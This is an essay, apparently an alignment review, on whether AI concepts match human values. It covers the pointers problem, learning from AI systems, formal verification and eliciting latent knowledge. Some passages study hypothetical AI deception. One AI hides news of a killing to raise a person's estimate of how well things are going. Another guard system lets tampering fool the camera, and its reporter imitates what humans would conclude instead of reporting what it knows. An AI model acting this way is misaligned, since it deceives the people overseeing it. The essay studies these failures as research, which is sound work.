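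Wentworth is mainly confident about the inputs to human values, the things people care about. He once put the probability at about 70% that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and these things are natural abstractions, and later raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), an essay on whether today's AI characters would remain aligned as they became superintelligent, doubts that there is a simple natural abstraction of the good. It says that people who think they have found one mostly seem to leave out a large part of its author's own values. If values are that complicated, a learner that favours simple explanations could find all the inputs and still be wrong about how values depend on them.

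Even so, getting the inputs right would help a great deal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers what would happen if human concepts did not translate into an AI's ontology at all. A system that cared about keeping humans around would apply its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that takes fewer resources to maintain but that we would not consider human. Instructions would fail for the same reason. Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who is very pessimistic about advanced AI, is basically right that AI systems will have alien concepts where it matters.

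Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement between humans and AIs on concepts about actions, and much less on "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI that doesn't experience effort might have no such concept, or might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. "Apple" and "gluon" are not reflective. Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective, and another participant in the discussion supported this view by noting that people care a great deal about their own emotional states and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot whose only goal was to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would hardly need to refer to itself.

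The best response is that facts about human minds are part of the world an AI has to predict. What people feel and want affects what they do, so a system that predicts people well should represent their feelings and wants, whether or not it has any of its own. The same goes for ideals that people fail to live up to. Knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make, and knowing what people are trying to express when they argue about ethics might help an AI predict their arguments. I find this persuasive for values that show up in behaviour or speech, but it leaves open how many of a person's values ever do.

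Wentworth and Lorell's *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) gives a reason to think that the most direct evidence about a person's values is private. They ask the reader to imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. The squirgle exists only on the screen, but a viewer can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. The squirgle is a useful concept because it gives a short description of many images. Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their own values in the same way, but from the brain's reward signals instead of images. For example, someone who thinks they value power may discover, when the chance comes, that they are too squeamish to tread on other people to get it. They have learned something about their values, which haven't changed.

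On this account, a person's values exist to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly explains the reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is an empirical claim and could be false. What counts as a person's values can also depend on the level of description. A commenter gives the example of rats that dislike salt until they have gone without it for long enough. We could say that the rats' values changed, or that they valued a stable salt level all along. By Wentworth and Lorell's test, the better description is the one that compresses the signals more. An AI system that has only the rats' behaviour, or a person's words, has only indirect evidence of those signals. It may be able to reconstruct them, but it and the person don't both observe them the way they can both observe a table.

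### Differences between cultures and periods

People in different cultures live in broadly the same physical world but value it differently. Wentworth has said that large cultural differences are his main reason to doubt that human values are a natural abstraction. But people's values can differ even when they depend on the same inputs. Two societies can both have the concept of liberty, and agree about who is free to do what, while disagreeing about why liberty matters and how much of it to give up for safety. They would find it hard to disagree about liberty if they did not share the concept.

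Culture can also affect the inputs to people's values. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a couple who have had both a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment. A priest might say the two were never married, while the commenter would say they were. Both could examine every document and interview every witness and still disagree, because they weigh religious, legal and traditional ideas of marriage differently. Deciding who counts as married therefore already involves values, even though "married" looks like a plain fact that those values take as an input.

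An AI that has learned about both traditions could predict each verdict about the couple, so cultural variation needn't prevent it from learning what a particular person values. The variation is a bigger problem for the idea that any large sample of human life would reveal the same set of "human values". Such a set would fail the redundancy condition for a natural latent, because nobody could recover it from the records of a single culture. Developers would still have to decide whose values the system should follow, and they can't settle that by observation.

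In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth distinguishes the things people actually yearn for from the things their culture says they should value. Written text contains a lot about these cultural ideals, so a system trained mainly on text might learn them much better than it learns people's values. The two are hard to separate, though, because culture also shapes what people yearn for. A child whose friends admire hard work may come to enjoy dutiful effort, but might have come to enjoy moments of insight if their parents had set them puzzles.

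Another objection is that a mind could learn modern human values only from data about modern humans. A mind that had studied only lifeless planets would have concepts of stars, gases and seas, but little reason to think of predators and prey. One that had studied only wild animals would not have formed the concept of luxury. Even a mind with a detailed record of medieval life might not arrive at the values people hold today, because each new layer of concepts depends on details of how it arose.

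Current AI systems do have enormous amounts of data about modern humans. They are in much the same position as a child, who learns most moral concepts from other people and does not have to derive them from physics. This seems to me an adequate answer for such systems, but it means that convergence depends on what data an AI learns from. It gives no reason to think that an AI trained mainly on molecular simulations or factory sensor data would find human values. The objection also applies to the future. If medieval data would not have revealed our values, data about us may not reveal what people will value after a few more centuries of experience and argument.

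### The pointers problem

Even if an AI system has learned from modern people and has a good concept of everything they care about, its developers still have to make it act on those things and not on how they appear. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) introduces this difficulty with an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person would much prefer a world without it, but it doesn't appear in the pictures, so they rank the two worlds about the same. If the pictures of a few other worlds include news photographs of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people dislike seeing mass killings in the news and don't mind the ones that go unreported.

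A simplified calculation shows why this is dangerous. Suppose someone values a mass killing at −100 and, if they see no reports of one, thinks there is a 1% chance it is happening anyway. An AI could do nothing, hide the reports, or prevent the killing in a way that has a downside the person would notice and value at −5.

| What the AI does | What the person sees | The person's estimate | The actual value |
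|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reports of a killing | −100 | −100 |
| Hides the reports | No reports | −1 | −100 |
| Prevents the killing | No reports, and the cost | −6 | −5 |

An AI that maximises the person's estimate of u will hide the reports. It will do so even if the person has a clear concept of a mass killing and the AI shares it, because the AI is maximising the expected value of u given what the person sees, while the person wants u itself to be high.

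If an AI listed the actions it could take, an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and an accurate model of the world could rank them. Real people can't trace all the effects of a complicated plan, and even if they could, they would often get the effects wrong. Some actions might not fit into their model of the world at all, just as a premodern thinker might have had no way to understand a proposal for genetic engineering.

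Watching what people do is also not enough to learn what they value. Suppose someone's values are a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ), where each X is the happiness of one person in the world. If a decision affects only X₃, they can compare f(X₃) under each option without working out the sum or thinking about the other people in it. This is how a person with a small brain can care about a very large world. But it also means we can't learn from their choices how they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect.

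A latent variable in someone's values may not match anything in the AI's model, or anything in the world. Some people care about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't make them happy, and persuading people that the ghosts are happy is no substitute. It isn't obvious what would count as helping someone whose idea of a good life centres on honouring their ancestors' ghosts. They might want to keep the rituals for the sake of the living, or abandon them, or take years to think about it.

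The mismatch can be less dramatic. Some psychologists think of depression as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, such as poor sleep, low mood and isolation, with no single underlying condition causing them. An AI that modelled every link between the symptoms might have no variable for depression, even though the person it was helping wanted most of all to be rid of it. Wentworth describes the resulting dilemma. An AI that adopts the human's model of the world will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but a better model may lack the variables that the human's values depend on.

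A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposed a way to carry values from one model to another. The person starts with a rough model whose states include "healthy" and "ill", and a function r that gives the value of each state. Every more detailed theory of the world must come with a map ι from its states to the rough ones, so the value of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). Two doctors can therefore both value health even if one believes that illness comes from an imbalance of humours and the other believes it comes from bacteria. A patient who changes their mind about which doctor is right can also continue to value health.

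This works well for health, because both theories have something for "ill" to refer to. It is less clear how it would work for ghosts, because a theory without ghosts would still have to map each of its states to a rough state in which the ghosts are content or unhappy. The reviewer also left open what an AI could be sure of learning when two hypotheses fit the same observations but differ in value. In a discussion of *What Is The Alignment Problem?* (2025), one commenter wrote that the biggest question the essay does not address is what "aligned" means for two goals in different ontologies.

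### Values that observation may never settle

Some variables do correspond to something in the world, but nobody has enough data to determine their values. You might hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never find out whether they are. Wentworth gives the example of paying to have your name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. You would be unhappy to learn that somebody had removed the plaque just before launch, but you might never find out. Anyone who cares about the welfare of all sentient creatures cares about creatures that no human knows exist.

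Other people's inner experience is a more common case. We want the people we love to be happy, not only to smile and say they are. Their faces and words are good evidence, but people can smile when they are miserable. Observing them in more detail doesn't guarantee an answer, because even a camera that recorded every muscle in someone's face would record only the face. A brain scan might provide more evidence, but we decide which patterns of brain activity indicate happiness partly by asking people how they feel.

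In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in the tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to actually do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just experience it. If he was right, two lives can be identical in everything the person observes but differ greatly in how well they satisfy that person's values.

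Some philosophers think people are reluctant to plug into an experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When people imagine learning that they have been in one all along, many say they would rather stay. This weakens the thought experiment as evidence that everyone values reality above pleasant experience. But the pointers problem arises even if most people care only to some degree about things beyond their own experience. It is hard to deny, for example, that parents who buy life insurance care about what happens to their children after they die.

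The machine is like the vault with two tampered cameras, except that a person's senses replace the cameras and there is no second set of senses to check them against.

### Whether shared observations are enough to fix the concepts

A defender of the overlap can accept all these cases and reply that people built the concepts involved from ordinary observations. People know what a genocide is from survivors, photographs and trials, and they apply the same concept to the hidden genocide that nobody has seen. An AI that learned from the same evidence would also have the concept and could apply it just as widely.

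The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a related reason for optimism. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so no one could have learned from his behaviour that he doesn't want one there, but it is easy to guess. He is also confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, feels the same way. We predict values like this from other values, such as health, and from beliefs about what scorpions do.

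He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value o has in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference o makes to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ. Suppose being stung is worth −50 to someone, not being stung is worth 0, and a scorpion in the bedroom raises the chance of a sting from 0 to 20%. Even if they have nothing against scorpions as such, the scorpion is worth 0.2 × (−50) = −10 to them. An AI could use the same method to predict how people would feel about a catastrophe that has never happened. De Font-Reaulx notes a complication for values that depend on false beliefs. If someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless, it isn't clear whether an AI should help them to smoke.

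The reply works best for unseen instances of familiar things. An undiscovered mass grave is the same kind of thing as an excavated one, so an AI that can recognise an excavated grave should know what it would mean for an undiscovered one to exist. The spacecraft plaque is also an easy case, since everyone knows what an engraved name is. So is a stranger's happiness, as long as the stranger is much like the people we know.

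The reply is weaker where several concepts fit all the shared observations. Suppose an AI learns about happiness from many conversations in which people who say they are happy really are. "Is happy" and "would say they are happy" then fit every example equally well, even though people care much more about the first. Cases in which somebody later admits to having pretended would help separate the two, and human writing contains many of them, but they cover only the pretences that came to light. With beings very different from us, such as octopuses or AI systems, people may agree about all the behaviour and still disagree about whether there is any experience behind it.

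Experience machines raise the same problem in an extreme form. People can understand the difference between a real friend and a perfect simulation of one, and they can explain it to an AI. They understand it by extending ideas they learned from ordinary mistakes about things like dreams, forgeries and stage sets, which later observations corrected. It's reasonable to expect an AI with the same evidence to extend these ideas in the same way, but if it extended them differently, no observation would correct it in the extreme case.

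Human values are therefore mostly about the world that people observe, in the sense that people learned the concepts from it. But observation does not always settle whether those values are satisfied. Journalists or satellites might still reveal a hidden genocide. An inspector could have checked the plaque before launch, but nobody can check it once the spacecraft has gone. Even if the buyer and an AI in charge of the launch had the same concept of an engraved name, the buyer would still have to trust the AI's report.

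## Can instruments, testimony and teaching bring an AI's extra information within human reach?

People already act on many things they cannot sense. A swimmer may put on sun cream because of the ultraviolet index, which measures light people cannot see. Those who think conditional convergence is enough for alignment hope that much of an AI system's extra information will reach people in a similar way, so that people can check the system's reports instead of taking them on trust.

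### How the overlap could grow

Wentworth gives the example of infrared and radio waves, which people cannot see but which became useful concepts as human abilities grew. People start with differences they can observe and build a theory to explain them. They then use the theory to predict further differences and to work out how to build an instrument that reveals them. A thermal camera, for example, shows heat as colours on a screen, and a firefighter who has used one for years may think about hot spots as easily as about doors and windows. Because the same physical laws connect everything that anyone could measure, two observers who begin with different senses and keep building instruments should end up with similar sets of observables.

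Wentworth thinks an AI's unfamiliar concepts will mostly be like snow, which newcomers to a cold place recognise at once as a kind of thing. He argues that general intelligence is useful when an agent doesn't know in advance what it will need. In a board game that reveals how to win only near the end, a good player spends the early turns collecting resources and information that would help in many different endings. A mind suited to such problems must be able to learn almost any natural concept when it needs to. Even if an AI cared about some obscure molecular pattern, Wentworth thinks he could probably understand it once he focused on it.

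He makes an exception for AI systems with so much hardware that they can use concepts too large to fit in a human brain. This exception could cover a lot, because a summary can be far smaller than the system it describes and still be too large for people. A trillion-number summary of an apple would be ten trillion times shorter than the atom-by-atom description, but reading it at one number a second would take more than 30,000 years. Harwood illustrates the same limit with a tarantula that would still have no good concept of Bulgaria even if it attended lectures on Bulgarian history and was elected president of Bulgaria in a landslide.

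Harwood's main objection concerns concepts that do fit. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, he observes that honeybees have a concept of the dance another bee performs when there is nectar about 40 metres away. People can learn what the dance means, but this took years of study that only someone who wants to understand bees would undertake. Harwood thinks it is misleading to say that two minds converge naturally if they share a concept only because one set out to learn it from the other. The translation may also be inexact. A commenter suggests that the bees may care about the effort of the flight, in which case "40 metres" is a human approximation that would be wrong on a windy day.

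Developers have strong reasons to want to know what their systems have noticed, so motivation is not much of a problem for alignment. The time needed to learn it is a more serious problem. Bees kept dancing in the same way while scientists studied them, but companies replace their AI models within months, and a new model may not have the same concepts as the old one. Unlike bees, however, AI systems can answer questions and at least try to explain what they have learned. How well that works depends on how much someone can learn from another's description.

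### Knowledge of colour without sight

Harwood supposes that a blind and deaf person with only a sense of smell would form different concepts from a sighted person who could not smell. One reply is that deafblind people use the same concepts as everyone else. Helen Keller learned to speak without hearing, and some deafblind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma.

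Colour is a harder case because touch cannot detect it. The philosopher John Locke inspired a common view that someone born blind could memorise that marigolds are yellow and tomatoes are red, but could never understand colour in any depth. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this view at Johns Hopkins University in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, much as sighted people did. The science writer Emma Barratt reports that when they knew only the category of an object that was entirely new to them, their inferences about its colour closely resembled those of sighted participants. Nobody could have told them the answers, so they must have learned something general about how colour works, almost certainly from language.

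Ordinary speech contains more of this general knowledge than one might expect. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, Bedny and Kim note that it sounds natural to call one red fruit redder than another, but odd to call it redder than a blue fruit. A listener could learn from such remarks that red comes in degrees and that blue is not a low degree of red. Blind people also place colour words on scales such as cold to hot or unripe to ripe much as sighted people do.

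The resemblance has limits. In an earlier study, described in the magazine Inverse, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups did equally well on most of the tasks. But *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, which reviews this work, notes that while both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind people could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when asked to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also associate red with being heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Testimony seems to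 convey the main structure of a concept better than details that few people mention, and a learner may know a fact about colour without using it where a sighted person would.

These studies support the view that people could learn concepts that depend on an AI's sensors, but they are less encouraging about whether people could check how the AI applies those concepts. A blind person who understands colour still can't tell whether a particular shirt is red without asking somebody or using a device that measures the colour and reads out the result. Blind people have advantages that people learning from an AI might lack. Millions of sighted people talk about colour, mostly without any reason to deceive, and a blind person can compare what different people say. Comparing the answers of ten copies of one AI model would be much less useful, because the copies would probably make the same mistakes.

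### What language models learn about the senses

A language model trained only on text has to learn about every sense from testimony. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how well models learn this way. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the results with ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, such as smelling a flower. The other five measured how much people experience it through actions with different parts of the body.

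People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used how much pairs of people agreed as their benchmark. The table gives the number of scales with no good evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Training data | General qualities | Senses | Bodily actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
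| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. This fits the idea that training on images helped, but GPT-4 surely differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and Gemini did not reach the human benchmark on any sensory scale despite being trained on images. All four models are several generations old, so the pattern across the three kinds of scale matters more than the scores.

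More specific testimony can close much of the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and bodily actions. They then measured how much the ratings differed between each pair of words. The correlation between the model's differences and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A model trained only on Dutch sensory ratings reached 0.58 on English words and also got better at rating bodily actions.

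Ratings of about 2,400 English words achieved what an enormous amount of ordinary text had not, which seems encouraging for anyone hoping to learn about unfamiliar sensors from descriptions. It is less clear what the model learned. When Wu and colleagues presented sensory information as questions and answers instead, the model did not improve on 5 of the 11 rating scales. Perhaps the rating exercises mainly taught it to express what it already knew on a scale from 0 to 5. The same doubt would arise about a person who had learned to repeat an AI's judgements in the AI's format.

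### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Chess gives a more direct test of whether people can learn from a machine that knows more than they do. In an experiment that Schut and colleagues published in 2025, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn concepts taken from the self-taught program AlphaZero. They could see everything AlphaZero saw, so the experiment tested whether they could learn new concepts without new observations.

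The researchers looked for each concept as a direction in the program's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Let z⁺ be the network's internal state at some point along the preferred continuation and z⁻ its state at the same point along a worse one. The researchers searched for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

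v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Such a vector stands for something that the preferred plan has more of, such as active pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things the plan avoids.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and measured whether it improved on others. They also required that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. The teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and the comparison with human games eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

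Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no verbal explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
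| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated the bishop to the same square. A few moves later, White could sacrifice the queen because of that weakness. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

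The experiment suggests that the very best players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the players may have improved because the new puzzles were easier or because they had started looking for stranger moves. All four players studied the solutions, so there was no untaught group to rule out these explanations. The concepts were also filtered before the players saw them. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but any that were too complicated for the earlier version of AlphaZero to learn would also have been rejected. The success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether people can learn AlphaZero's most difficult concepts.

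The players also had much in common with their teacher. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network even though it had never seen a human game. However, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that another network of grandmaster strength represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers are responsible for the network's superior play, so the ideas people would gain most from learning may be the furthest from the ones they have.

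### New words for a model's concepts

A chess program can demonstrate an idea by playing it. For most other subjects people need words, and Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, argues that existing human languages lack enough of the right ones. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried adding some. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers added one new word and adjusted its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example paired a request using the new word with an answer of the kind it was meant to describe, such as a one-sentence reply. Afterwards they could ask the model what the word meant.

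A model's answer to that question might be wrong, so they tested it by putting the model's description in the prompt in place of the new word. If b is the model's usual score for some quality, t the score of the training examples and x the score with the description, then the description closes a fraction

(x − b) / (t − b)

of the gap. The researchers tried this with a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on seven concepts such as flattery, brevity and giving wrong answers. On average the new words closed 92% of the gap and the model's longer descriptions closed 83%, while even the best one-word synonyms closed only 39%. Some descriptions left out the main point. One new word made the model say "like" about as often as the training examples did, but the model's description of that word closed just 32% of the gap.

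When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking the model to "give me a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same word cut the median reply of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have the right effect on models but people see them as unrelated. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than a list of three ingredients. Hewitt adds that a plain request for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same clipped tone, so in one respect "lack" described what the model had learned better than the researchers' own label did.

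Machine-only synonyms cast doubt on the hope that AI systems will explain their concepts to us. The word "lack" did well in a test of its effect on a model, but it wouldn't help a person predict what the model was about to do. A test of human understanding would need people to predict the model's behaviour in new cases from the description. People had also chosen the seven concepts, so the researchers could recognise a bad description. This would have been harder with a concept that only the model had. They did teach the model one such concept, answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, and could get more or less of it by using the new word. That control is useful even without a definition, but it doesn't tell people whether the quality they are controlling is a good one.

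### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes check a claim without understanding the reasons for it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero other than those at −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2.

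The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Alpöge decided against publishing a written version because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof.

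This was possible because Lean divides a proof into very small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks the steps. These checks don't depend on the proof's overall strategy. If every step passes and the kernel works as intended, the conclusion is true, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. In case the kernel was faulty, the verifiers also ran several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers worked on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the result. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors,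 according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is really the Riemann hypothesis or an easier statement that resembles it, so people had to rely on their own understanding. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the formal statement of the hypothesis that mathematicians had already written for Mathlib. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the verifiers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and they found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. People therefore needed to understand a short statement and the definitions behind it, but none of the 17 million lines used to prove it.

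Humans may yet come to understand the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, observed soon after the announcement that no human understood it yet. But Rubinstein has drafted an explanation of its methods for other mathematicians, and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Both efforts are easier because the people involved know the proof is correct, so they aren't wasting their time on a subtle mistake.

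Claims about harm or consent have no such checker. Suppose a hospital's AI system reports that a patient has consented to an operation. The hospital could formally define consent as having received certain information, answered five questions about it correctly and signed a form. A program could then check the records against that definition as reliably as Lean checks a proof. But a patient could answer all five questions correctly and still misunderstand the one risk that would have changed their mind. *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, an article in the mathematics newsletter breakingmath, compares this gap between a specification and what people meant by it to the alignment problem. The records could also be false, especially if the AI system wrote them. Mathematical proofs avoid this second problem because they don't depend on observations of the world.

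Anything that replaced the checker would need evidence about the patient that isn't in the records, from a source the AI system doesn't control. It would also need the judgement to notice when someone meets the formal definition of consent without really consenting. An independent doctor who talks to the patient can provide some of both. But doctors make mistakes, they can't interview everyone affected by a system that makes millions of decisions, and the system may have persuaded the patient before the doctor arrives.

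People can check some claims about harm without understanding why they are true. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see whether patients lay still during an operation and woke up after it. Where the effects are harder to see, a randomised trial can compare patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't. Such a trial could also test a drug that an AI had designed for reasons nobody could follow. It requires an outcome people can observe, enough cases to count and time to wait for results. It can't show in advance that an action is safe if the first failure would be a catastrophe, and it can't detect a harm that leaves no trace in anything people measure.

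Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, AI systems will improve fastest where results can be checked. They could then be far ahead of people in mathematics and engineering while their claims about consent remain as hard to confirm as they are now.

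## What goes wrong when an AI predicts through variables people cannot check?

An AI system might recommend a plan for running a country's power grid through a severe storm. People can observe whether the plan does what they want, because they can see whether the lights stay on. But someone has to approve it before the storm, and it may consist of thousands of switch settings whose combined effect the AI predicts with variables no engineer has ever used. If the AI predicts from those variables that the grid will survive the night but won't restart after the next fault, the engineers need to know that before they approve the plan.

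The strongest case against relying on the overlap is based on plans like this. Even if people's final values concern only things they can observe, they also need intermediate facts to judge a plan, and some of these may lie outside the overlap. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives as examples which technologies will matter and whether somebody is manipulating the people in charge. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on a few easily measured metrics. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would use up its customers' goodwill, and it would eventually be unable to hire anyone, all while the metrics looked fine. He worries that people who can ask an AI only about things they can check would run their affairs the same way.

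### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this worry into a research problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, while the owner watches through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video that would follow. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

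Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief at the door, while another lets the thief take the diamond and hang a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted videos look equally good, so the search does not favor stopping the thief. This is the pointers problem again, but here the system contains the information that people lack. The predictor must somehow represent the picture to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report such information.

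Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras. They don't want to depend on this, because a capable enough system may find plans that fool every camera, and the owner would keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

Instead, they add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases they can't follow.

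Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents as true. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every position in the building, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and describes it in words. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

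Suppose people label 1,000 training cases correctly. Some include tampering, but only obvious tampering, like a thief spray-painting the camera lens. Later, in ten cases, a thief takes the diamond and leaves no sign of the theft in the video.

| Reporter | 1,000 training cases | Ten later cases with undetected tampering | Accuracy over all 1,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 correct | 10 correct | 100% |
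| Human simulator | 1,000 correct | 0 correct | 99% |

Training accuracy could not have told the two reporters apart. Let T be the hypothesis that training has produced the direct translator, S the hypothesis that it has produced the human simulator, and D the reporter's answers on the training cases. By Bayes' rule,

P(T | D) / P(S | D) = [P(D | T) / P(D | S)] · [P(T) / P(S)].

Both reporters would give exactly the same answers, so the ratio in the first bracket is 1 and the odds do not change. A million more cases of the same kind would not change them. The usual precaution of testing the reporter on cases held back from training would not change them either, if people can follow those cases too.

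Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, just as they would undermine alignment by default. If hidden tampering had fooled the labellers in 5 of the 1,000 cases, the human simulator would still match every label, while the direct translator would match only 995.

### Why the human simulator may be easier to learn

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, other factors, such as simplicity, determine which one training produces. The direct translator ought to have the advantage of being simpler, because it only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, whereas a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world.

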